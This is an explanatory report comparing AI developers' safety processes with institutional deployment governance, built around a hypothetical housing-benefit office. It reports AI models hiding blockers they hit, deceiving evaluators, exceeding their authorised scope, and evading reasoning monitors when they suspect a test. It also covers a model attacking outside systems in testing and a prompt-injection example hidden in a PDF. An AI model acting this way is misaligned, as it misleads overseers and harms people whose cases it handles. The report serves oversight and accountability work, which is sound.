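# AI developers' safety processes, adopting institutions' governance, and who answers for the consequences

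## What a developer's safety process and an institution's governance each decide

Before an organisation uses an AI model to help make decisions about people, two parties have to give their approval. The developer, which is the company that trained the model, decides whether to release it. The institution adopting the model, such as a hospital, bank, employer or public agency, decides whether to use it on its own cases and on what terms.

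This report uses an invented county housing-benefit office as its example, with illustrative figures that later sections add to. The office handles 50,000 applications a year from tenants who need help with their rent. It buys a product that runs on a general AI model, the kind that answers questions and drafts text for anyone. The product recommends granting or refusing each application, and a caseworker then signs the decision. These are AI-assisted decisions, meaning that an AI output materially influenced them, whoever signed.

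### From the developer to the applicant

The developer knows the most about the model, including what went into its training, how it behaves under attack and which tests it failed. It can retrain the model, add safeguards, withdraw it, or tighten its usage policy (the rules on what customers may do with it). It normally doesn't know the county's rent limits or how many files a caseworker clears in a day. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) lists similar blind spots, including local regulation, contractual duties and the customer's internal chain of approval. Wang is promoting a governance scheme for institutions, but the list is sound even if one rejects the scheme.

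An application vendor, which is sometimes the developer itself, turned the model into a benefits product. The vendor's engineers wrote the model's standing instructions, chose which documents it receives with each application, and decided that it would produce a recommendation rather than, say, a list of missing papers. They can change all of that and can often swap one model for another, but they usually cannot inspect the model's training.

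The county, as the institution, decides which applications go through the product, how many minutes a caseworker gets for each, whether a refusal needs a second signature, and when to switch the product off. Statutes call a party in this position the "deployer", and EU law calls the supplier of a model or system its "provider".

The caseworker has the file and the recommendation, and can decide against it, at least formally. The applicant, who has only a letter, can send more documents, complain or appeal, but may not know that a model was involved.

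Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, describe much the same chain and conclude that no single party has a complete view of the system's behaviour or risk. They also list the records each party can produce: evaluation reports from the developer, application logs from the vendor, role allocations and audit trails from the institution, and sign-offs from the professional. In their scheme, the applicant is someone the others answer to.

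### Two approvals side by side

A developer's safety process consists of the evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), release review, safety reporting and monitoring that the company applies to its own model. Deployment governance consists of the rules, roles, tests and records through which an institution decides on, runs and answers for a particular use of AI.

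| | Developer's safety process | Deployment governance |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | May this model be released? | May we decide these cases this way? |
| Object examined | The model and its safeguards, across all the uses customers may find for it | One use: the product, the county's rules, the caseworkers, the applicants, the appeal route |
| Harms counted | Mainly severe harm on a large scale, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Wrongful refusals, wrongful awards, delay, higher error rates for some groups |
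| Who signs | The developer's leadership | A named owner: the person in the institution who accepts the risk and can stop the use |
| To whom the signer answers | The developer's board, and regulators where a law requires it | Applicants, appeal bodies, auditors, the elected council, the courts |

Developers' safety processes and institutions' governance differ most in the harms they cover. Most of developers' published safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026); a minority also cover unlawful discrimination at scale. The thresholds are high. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, since revised, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier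 Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and a trade-press summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

If the county office wrongly refused 2% of its applications, and each refusal cost a household $500 a month, 1,000 households would lose a total of $6 million a year. That is less than 1% of even the lower threshold, and the losses would come from 1,000 separate refusals rather than one incident. This is not a criticism of the threshold, which was written for catastrophes. But a developer could follow its framework exactly without ever considering a housing-benefit refusal.

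Different people also sign off on the developer's and the institution's decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A tenant whom the county refuses has standing with the county but not in OpenAI's procedure.

Neither approval can replace the other. The county cannot find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and it should not have to. It also shares the model with many other customers. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it, which reliability engineers call a common-mode failure. If forty counties buy products that run on the same model, all forty products may have the same defect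 even if each county reviewed its own carefully, and the developer is best placed to fix it at the source. Developers can also make the counties' work easier. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends that developers explain to the builders of downstream systems what their evaluations were for and what they do not cover.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

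These three words overlap in ordinary use, and philosophers have not fully separated them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes responsibility as intertwined with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role and causation.

Suppose the county raises its rent limits in April, and an engineer at the vendor forgets to load the new ones. The product recommends refusing a tenant whose rent is between the old and new limits. The caseworker signs the refusal, and the tenant falls into arrears.

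*Responsibility* connects a party to an outcome through a task that was theirs or conduct that helped cause it. The engineer is responsible for the stale limits. The caseworker is also partly responsible if checking the limit was part of the job and there was time to do it.

*Accountability*, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it, is a relation between an actor and a "forum": the actor has a duty to explain and justify a decision, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. Drawing on Bovens, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) identifies four things any working arrangement has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the county, the head of benefits might be accountable to the appeal tribunal for the refusal whenever a tenant appeals. This can hold even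 though the head of benefits had no involvement with the rent limits, because an accountable person need not have caused the harm. As Cooper and colleagues note, a position in the hierarchy or the capacity to give an explanation can be reason enough.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for or remedy a harm. The county may owe the tenant back-payments, and the vendor may owe the county something under their contract.

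The duty to explain and the duty to compensate can fall on different people. The head of benefits may have to justify the refusal before the tribunal, while the county's insurer pays all the compensation and never has to explain anything to the tenant. People often conflate responsibility with liability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this. A search for whoever must compensate can overlook the question of who owes an explanation.

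Transparency is a fourth, separate matter. Publishing a system card, the report of a model's safety tests and safeguards, discloses information, but it does not make the developer answer to the tenant for her refusal. Chaturvedi and colleagues use the phrase "publication without consequence" to describe transparency without accountability.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

A safe model and a competent office do not guarantee a safe service. Safety engineers have long distrusted the assumption that safe parts make a safe whole. Their discipline, system safety, began in the 1950s with aerospace engineers working on American intercontinental missiles, as the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson recounts in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), states the principle: "Safety is a system property, not a component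 property".

The reasoning starts from the difference between safety and reliability, which Leveson (2026) illustrates in *Safety-III* with a gun. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointing away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe. The same shot in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, though the gun works just as well. Unlike reliability, which is a property of the component itself, safety depends on the component's surroundings. Engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts interact and nobody can find it by inspecting them one at a time. Leveson's hospital example is closer to the benefit office. A laboratory can analyse a specimen badly, but the adverse events that are hardest to prevent come from flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician, perhaps through the electronic record that connects them.

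The case that institutions buying AI should probably know best comes from aviation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was evidence enough. That record was real, but it was evidence about a different system, because the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing did not communicate to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

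Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A model's scores on benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment describe a component. Kroll and colleagues consider good scores necessary but not sufficient to establish safety. They also warn that taking a manufacturer's word that a component rarely fails gives the buyer a false sense of control. One of their examples is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but they used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs.

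The international reference for what would make the county's service safe is ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the two standards bodies confirmed in July 2025. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Some risk always remains after safeguards are in place, and somebody has to decide to accept this residual risk.

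The Guide also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Safer design comes first, then guards, then information for users, and information must not replace the other two. In the benefit office, a safer design might let the product recommend granting a benefit but never refusing one. A second signature on each refusal would be a guard, and a sentence in the manual telling caseworkers to use their own judgement would be information.

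Guide 51 limits harm to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. A wrongful refusal of housing benefit is not in itself any of these, although it could lead to an eviction that makes someone ill. Leveson's definition fits better because it treats safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The county and its tenants can decide for themselves that wrongful refusal is such a loss.

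Both definitions leave open who decides what is tolerable, and Singhal's criticism of developers starts there. Developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards sufficient, so they answer for themselves a question that Guide 51 refers to society's values. Singhal would rather call the result security, meaning the enforcement of limits the developer set for its model. The change of name seems to matter less than a narrower point in the same argument, that a model has only the information it receives and cannot independently establish what the deploying organisation is using it for. For example, a model cannot tell from an application file whether a caseworker will spend ten minutes or ten seconds on its recommendation. Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary, but leaves open how well they work.

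The institution's resources and ability to oversee the tool therefore count as part of the system. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025), an opinion article, contrasts two organizations that could be using the same software: a multinational with lawyers and audit procedures, and a small recruitment platform that runs an off-the-shelf tool and can barely oversee it.

### The problem of many hands

If safety belongs to the whole system, each party can easily conclude that it is someone else's responsibility. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty in computing as the "problem of many hands," a phrase Dennis Thompson had used in the title of a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials.

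Nissenbaum argued that the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where anyone made the decision behind it, a point she revisits with Cooper and colleagues. She found this problem at four levels. Within a company, no one person is responsible for all the choices in its software. Separate groups of engineers write different parts and add code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs. It also runs on hardware, which can fail in ways that look like software errors. All four problems can be present in one incident.

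General AI models make responsibility harder to assign, because the component that a vendor buys is itself the work of many people. Its developer designed it for a wide range of purposes, and the vendor applies it to one. When that gap leads to harm, Cooper and colleagues find it hard to separate the developer's duty to state the limits of appropriate use from the user's duty to check that the component suits the task. The county could reasonably say that the vendor should have tested the product on irregular incomes, and the vendor could reply that the county never mentioned how many of its tenants have them.

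It can even be unclear who deserves the explanation. Suppose the product makes more mistakes about self-employed tenants than about others. One of them is wrongly refused, but all of them faced the higher risk, so the county has to work out whether it owes an explanation to her or to the whole group.

Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability, and the benefit office could run into each. People treat errors as inevitable "bugs". If the vendor advertised an error rate of 2%, the 1,000 wrongful refusals are within expectations, and no single refusal looks like anybody's fault. People also blame the computer, as when a caseworker tells a tenant that the system refused her. And software companies keep ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them in their terms of service.

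Cooper and colleagues think harms can still be traced despite this, and they call the tracing a technical challenge that people can address. But tracing requires information, and Chaturvedi and colleagues report that organisations routinely deploy language models without a named accountable person, a record of how an output came about, or a defined route to correction. Much of the literature they reviewed is conceptual or rests on simulations, so it cannot show how common these omissions are among benefit offices. For the tenant with the outdated rent limit, tracing the harm depends on whether someone recorded which limits the product was using on the day it recommended refusing her.

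## Reading the developer's safety evidence

The county's benefits office cannot inspect the model inside its product, but it can read what the developer publishes about it, usually in two documents. In a safety framework, the developer sets out which dangers it looks for in all its models and what it will do if it finds them. In a system card, it reports how one model did. Both documents are long and mostly about dangers a benefits office will never face. Readers can pick out the useful findings more easily if they know how the developer arrived at them.

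### From evaluation to release

OpenAI describes its safety process in two frameworks. It called the older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework applies parts of that approach to legal requirements in California and the EU.

The process starts with a list of dangers. The newer framework lists four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability for each danger except manipulation. A model reaches the second cyber tier, for example, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find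 and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

Capability evaluations then show roughly which tier a new model belongs to. Testers can't stage a real attack, so they measure proxies, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores count as a warning. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also looks at red-teaming by human experts, consultations and evaluations by third parties. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier when it could not rule this out.

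After adding safeguards, OpenAI judges the remaining risk. If it considers that risk too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and OpenAI publishes a system card at launch. It then monitors use with classifiers (programs that flag suspicious activity), human review and investigations. For its most capable models, it considers every six months whether the risk report needs updating.

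The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how quickly a developer can go from first identifying a possible risk to publishing its safety evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company concluded that it did, because with the right tools and access the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated at this level. The rating did not prevent the release but required stronger safeguards. The system card is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first determination.

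Models can also be dangerous before they are released. That summer an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and extended its monitoring. When an alarm indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

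OpenAI added these requirements on top of the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and promised to revise the framework to match. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes the company as still working on a text to codify them. Anyone who relied on the published framework that autumn therefore had an incomplete picture of OpenAI's practice, which in this case was stricter than the text.

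Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow a similar pattern with their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, ties new safeguards to capability levels that the company defines and periodically revises. Singhal reports that, for models with some capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, Anthropic recommends as an industry standard a strong argument that the models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. A recommendation to the whole industry is weaker than a condition a developer sets on its own releases, and the two can appear close together in the same document.

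Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels", as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI also wants to build towards safety cases, but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

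### Who can stop a release

At all three companies, the decision to release stays inside the company. The clearest recent example of a refusal is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

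Both of these faults can do damage in everyday use. A benefits product that misreports what it did with an application would cause trouble in any office. The developer's review therefore protected ordinary customers here, even though its thresholds cover catastrophes such as bioweapon attacks and cyberattacks.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that it was OpenAI's to make. The company dropped the model a day before its developer conference, and users promised to switch to Anthropic. A competitor under the same commercial pressure might decide differently. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. That would remove the conflict of interest, though a government would still depend heavily on the developer for access and information, at least at first.

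The internal arrangements can also change in ways that outsiders find hard to follow. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI's written rules have changed too. It had once promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but under the April 2025 revision it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). A county that relies on a commitment in a framework should at least note the framework's version and date.

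### Harms large enough to count

The threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

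The county's 1,000 wrongful refusals cost its tenants $6 million a year. Annual losses would pass $1 billion only across about 167 such counties, with 167,000 wrongly refused households. Even that total would make no difference, because a refusal that a caseworker reads and signs doesn't fit any of the ways of causing harm that the statute lists. This would hold even if a single faulty model update had caused all the losses and a lawyer argued that they were one incident.

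### What the law makes developers publish

Developers began publishing frameworks and system cards voluntarily. Three American states and the EU have since made some of this mandatory. The New York entries below follow *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, and the Illinois entries follow *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

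| | Applies from | What the developer must disclose | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Its safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | No compulsory annual audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Its safety framework, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No compulsory annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit of large developers from 2028 |
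| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Underlying duties from August 2025 | Its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing the voluntary EU code is one way to show that they do. All four regimes also require developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines differ.

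These laws have given outsiders some things to check. OpenAI commits to reassessing its framework at least once every 12 months and to publishing the reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. It also names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk.

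SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its published framework and can penalize it for failing to, but the developer writes that framework itself. Singhal points out that the statute creates no new liability for harm that AI causes. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, but not before 2028. If the auditors mainly compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the county can take a clean result as evidence that the developer kept its commitments about catastrophes, but not as evidence about refusals.

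### Sorting the findings in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models: GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one for everyday work. Suppose the county's vendor has just moved its product to Astra, and the head of benefits wants to know which parts of the card matter to the office.

The card's findings on "blocker deception", meaning that a model runs into an obstacle and keeps quiet about it, should worry her. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In a benefits office, the missing file could be a bank statement that failed to upload. If the product estimates the tenant's income without it and recommends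 refusal, the caseworker sees an ordinary recommendation and has no reason to look for the gap. OpenAI's tests can't show how often this would happen with housing applications, but they show the head of benefits what to test before relying on the product.

OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has results on prompt injection and hallucination, both of which are relevant to an office. In prompt injection, text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. An applicant could, for example, hide an instruction to recommend approval in a PDF. Hallucination is false output presented as fact, such as a rent figure that appears nowhere in the file.

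Much of a system card gives her nothing to act on. A model's ability to exploit unknown software flaws has no bearing on whether it reads a tenancy agreement correctly. The county's IT security staff may care about the cyber rating if the product can run code on county systems, but the rating doesn't help anyone decide about refusals. The page counts give an idea of the priorities. In the GPT-6 Astra card, hallucinations take up about one page, and the chapter on whether overseers can detect bad behaviour, partly by reading the model's reasoning, is about 28 pages long. None of the headings in the first nine chapters mentions bias or error rates for different groups of people. This is reasonable for a document about severe risks, but a county worried about self-employed tenants will have to look elsewhere for evidence.

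A good result may also depend on a product the county doesn't use. OpenAI found that instructions it had added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the failures to mention obstacles. The county's vendor writes its own instructions, so the county doesn't get this improvement unless the vendor has added something similar. Even then, wording that works on programming tasks may work less well on housing files. The same caution applies to any safeguard the developer runs in its own applications. The head of benefits would have to ask the vendor which of the card's safeguards are active in the benefits product, and how the vendor knows.

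### What developers leave out

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Scores fell sharply, but the two years are not directly comparable. For 2025 the researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use, so a developer that disclosed as much as the year before could have lost points. They also scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Wan, Klyman and colleagues still conclude that transparency got worse, and the 2025 scores are low even without the comparison.

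The range of scores is probably more useful to a buyer than the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a vendor that can choose between models can also choose how much evidence its customers will get. Because the index measures disclosure rather than quality, a developer that openly reports poor results can score well.

Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Information about use and effects would matter most to the county. Forty other benefits offices may already be using the same model and may have found the same fault, but the developer is unlikely to have published that.

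### When a model suspects a test

All the results in a system card rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which has become doubtful. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI found that Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

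A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *q* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *p* its rate when it suspects nothing. The tester sees only the mixture:

observed rate = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

Suppose the model hides a missing document in 1% of test runs, and that it suspects a test in 80% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of those. Every lapse then comes from the other 20% of runs, so *p* is 5%. If 5,000 of the county's 50,000 applications lack a document, the office would expect 50 silent omissions a year based on the published rate, but it would get 250. These numbers are invented, and a model might behave no better when it suspects a test, in which case the published rate would be right. The office cannot tell which case it is in from the observed rate alone.

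When a model suspects it is being tested, good behaviour is less reassuring than it looks, but misbehaviour is still a reason for concern. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Jackson reports that Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still thought the attacks mattered, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

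Developers try to make tests resemble real work so that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI simulated deployment using traffic from its own staff's coding agents. A benefits office can do this more simply by testing a model on closed applications, which are less likely to look like a test because they are real cases.

### Outside tests

Outside testing removes one source of doubt, the developer's interest in a good result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes alignment evaluations by the AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety research organisation. Outside testing doesn't solve the problem of test awareness, because a model can detect an outsider's test as easily as one run by its developer.

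Any result, whether from the developer or an outside evaluator, also applies only to the model tested. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will perform. The county needs to know exactly which model its product runs on, especially since the vendor can swap models.

Other outsiders work on the developer's premises. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would admit staff from four research organisations to assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

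Many safety researchers found the actual programme much narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

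Von Arx's complaint seems justified, because employees are most likely to know what the documents omit. Even so, four organisations with limited access can check more of OpenAI's claims than any customer could. The county benefits indirectly if these checks make system cards more trustworthy.

### The conscience fallacy

Singhal's criticism that developers define and judge their own safety is part of a larger argument about where a model's judgement comes from. Singhal traces a model's conduct mainly to four human sources: the data people produced, the rankings people gave its outputs, the written principles it learned from (such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models), and the thresholds that determine its safeguards. In this sense, the model's conscience is "on loan". The conscience fallacy is the belief that a system is safe because somebody has installed a conscience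 in its most visible component.

Singhal sees two dangers in this belief. One is false assurance, because the model has no access to what other people and systems do with its answers. The other is that the search for responsibility stops too early. If everyone agrees that the model failed, the developer responds with a new safeguard or a revised constitution, and the people whose decisions led to the failure never appear in the record. Singhal thinks people then blame the machine for what humans did, which is the opposite of the "moral crumple zone" described by the anthropologist M. C. Elish, in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that the operator barely controlled.

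Under SB 53, for example, one kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The statute makes an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception. The evaluator is therefore the only human role in the definition, which leaves out whoever configured or instructed the model outside a test.

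In Singhal's view, the strongest objection is that developers already use their frameworks to assess deployment risk and residual harm, and to assign responsibility within the company. This objection has a good deal of support. OpenAI draws on monitoring after release and experience with models already in use when it assesses risk, and it considers how it will distribute a model when choosing safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release to customers. Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary and that starting from its capabilities is reasonable, but replies that the developer still decides which risks are tolerable.

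On that narrower point Singhal seems to be right. Under its framework, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their views but doesn't have to. The objection does refute any suggestion that developers look only at the model and not at its use. But "deployment" in these frameworks means release to customers in general. OpenAI's monitoring might detect someone using the county's account to plan a cyberattack, but it can't detect that a tenant didn't get a benefit she was entitled to.

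Singhal proposes that developers who keep their training practices closed should have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. Developers who register those practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognised standard. Both changes would need legislation and would meet resistance. A more modest proposal is that incident reports should record who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. The county could add this to its own forms immediately. In the case of the outdated rent limits, the record would include the engineer who forgot to load the new limits and the caseworker who signed the refusal.

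## Naming an owner and approving the use

An incident report can name the people responsible for a failure only if the institution assigned their roles beforehand. In the benefit office, someone must decide whether the product may recommend refusals, and someone must be able to switch it off. An approval procedure settles both matters before the first live application.

### The approval, step by step

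The county starts by listing the system in an inventory, with its vendor, its underlying model and the department that uses it. AI can arrive without anyone asking for it. The US Government Accountability Office reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) that companies sometimes introduced AI to federal agencies that had set no specific requirements for it. Staff can also make their own. According to *The VIBE-HI framework*, Epic, which sells electronic records systems to hospitals, announced a platform in March 2026 that lets any health-system employee set up AI agents without writing code. An inventory built from purchase orders would miss anything that came with a software update or that a caseworker set up.

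The county then states the product's purpose and the uses it excludes. "Supports benefit decisions" is too vague, because it would also cover detecting fraud. "Recommends granting or refusing new applications for housing benefit" is narrow enough for an auditor to notice when someone uses the product for anything else.

The county then rates how much depends on the output, based on volume and the harm that one wrong output can do to a person. It also helps to ask what a caseworker would do without the recommendation. If she would have to open the file and start again, she relies on it heavily, even though she signs every decision herself.

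The owner needs the authority to stop the product without asking anyone, and a deputy who has the same authority when she is away. In the county, the owner should be the head of benefits, who already answers for refusals. The head of IT can tell whether the software is running but not whether a refusal was right. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies operate, gives them similar advice in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. OMB encourages agencies to let the officials who answer for a programme's results accept the risk of using AI in it.

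Someone who had no part in choosing or configuring the product then argues against it. The owner reads the objections before she signs, and the county keeps the objections and its answers on file. The approval she signs should include specific terms that an appeal tribunal can later check, such as a limit on wrongful refusals, rather than a statement that "the risks are acceptable", which nobody can verify.

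The county has to be able to refuse the product until the final decision, so approval should come before the contract. Refusing is hardly possible once the county has paid for three years and moved half its caseworkers to other jobs. If nobody signs the approval, the product stays off. Refusing has drawbacks too, since tenants may wait longer for their money, and the county should record its reasons for refusing as carefully as its reasons for approving.

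### A decision record for the benefit office

The county's record could fit on one page. Its $300 million figure assumes that every application succeeds and that each award is worth $500 a month.

| Entry | What the county writes |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits product from the vendor, running on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Purpose | Recommend granting or refusing new applications for housing benefit |
| Excluded uses | Detecting fraud, reviewing existing awards, measuring caseworkers' performance |
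| What depends on it | High: 50,000 applications and up to $300 million in awards a year; a wrongful refusal can lead to arrears and eviction |
| Owner | Head of benefits, who can stop the product the same day; her deputy in her absence |
| Independent challenge | An internal auditor and an appeals officer, neither of whom helped choose the product |
| Their objections | The model may not mention a missing document; nobody has checked results for self-employed tenants; nobody is responsible for loading new rent limits |
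| Answers | The test will cover missing documents and self-employed tenants; the policy manager will check the rent limits every April |
| Decision | The office may test the product on closed applications. It may not use it on live ones |
| Risk accepted now | Tenants' closed files pass through the vendor's system. Signed: head of benefits |
| Condition for live use | No more wrongful refusals than caseworkers make without the product, overall and among self-employed tenants |
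| Expiry | Permission to test ends after three months unless the head of benefits renews it |

The head of benefits has approved only a test. That approval expires, so the test cannot become routine use unnoticed during a busy spring. The two objections about the model came from reading its system card and from knowing the county's tenants, and neither required access to the model.

### How US banks challenge a model

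US banks have had federal guidance on this kind of approval since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced that guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes SR 26-2 as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is a few pages long.

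Its central practice is "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Standing is probably the easiest to neglect. A junior analyst at the county might well notice that nobody loads the rent limits, but the head of benefits might never hear about it.

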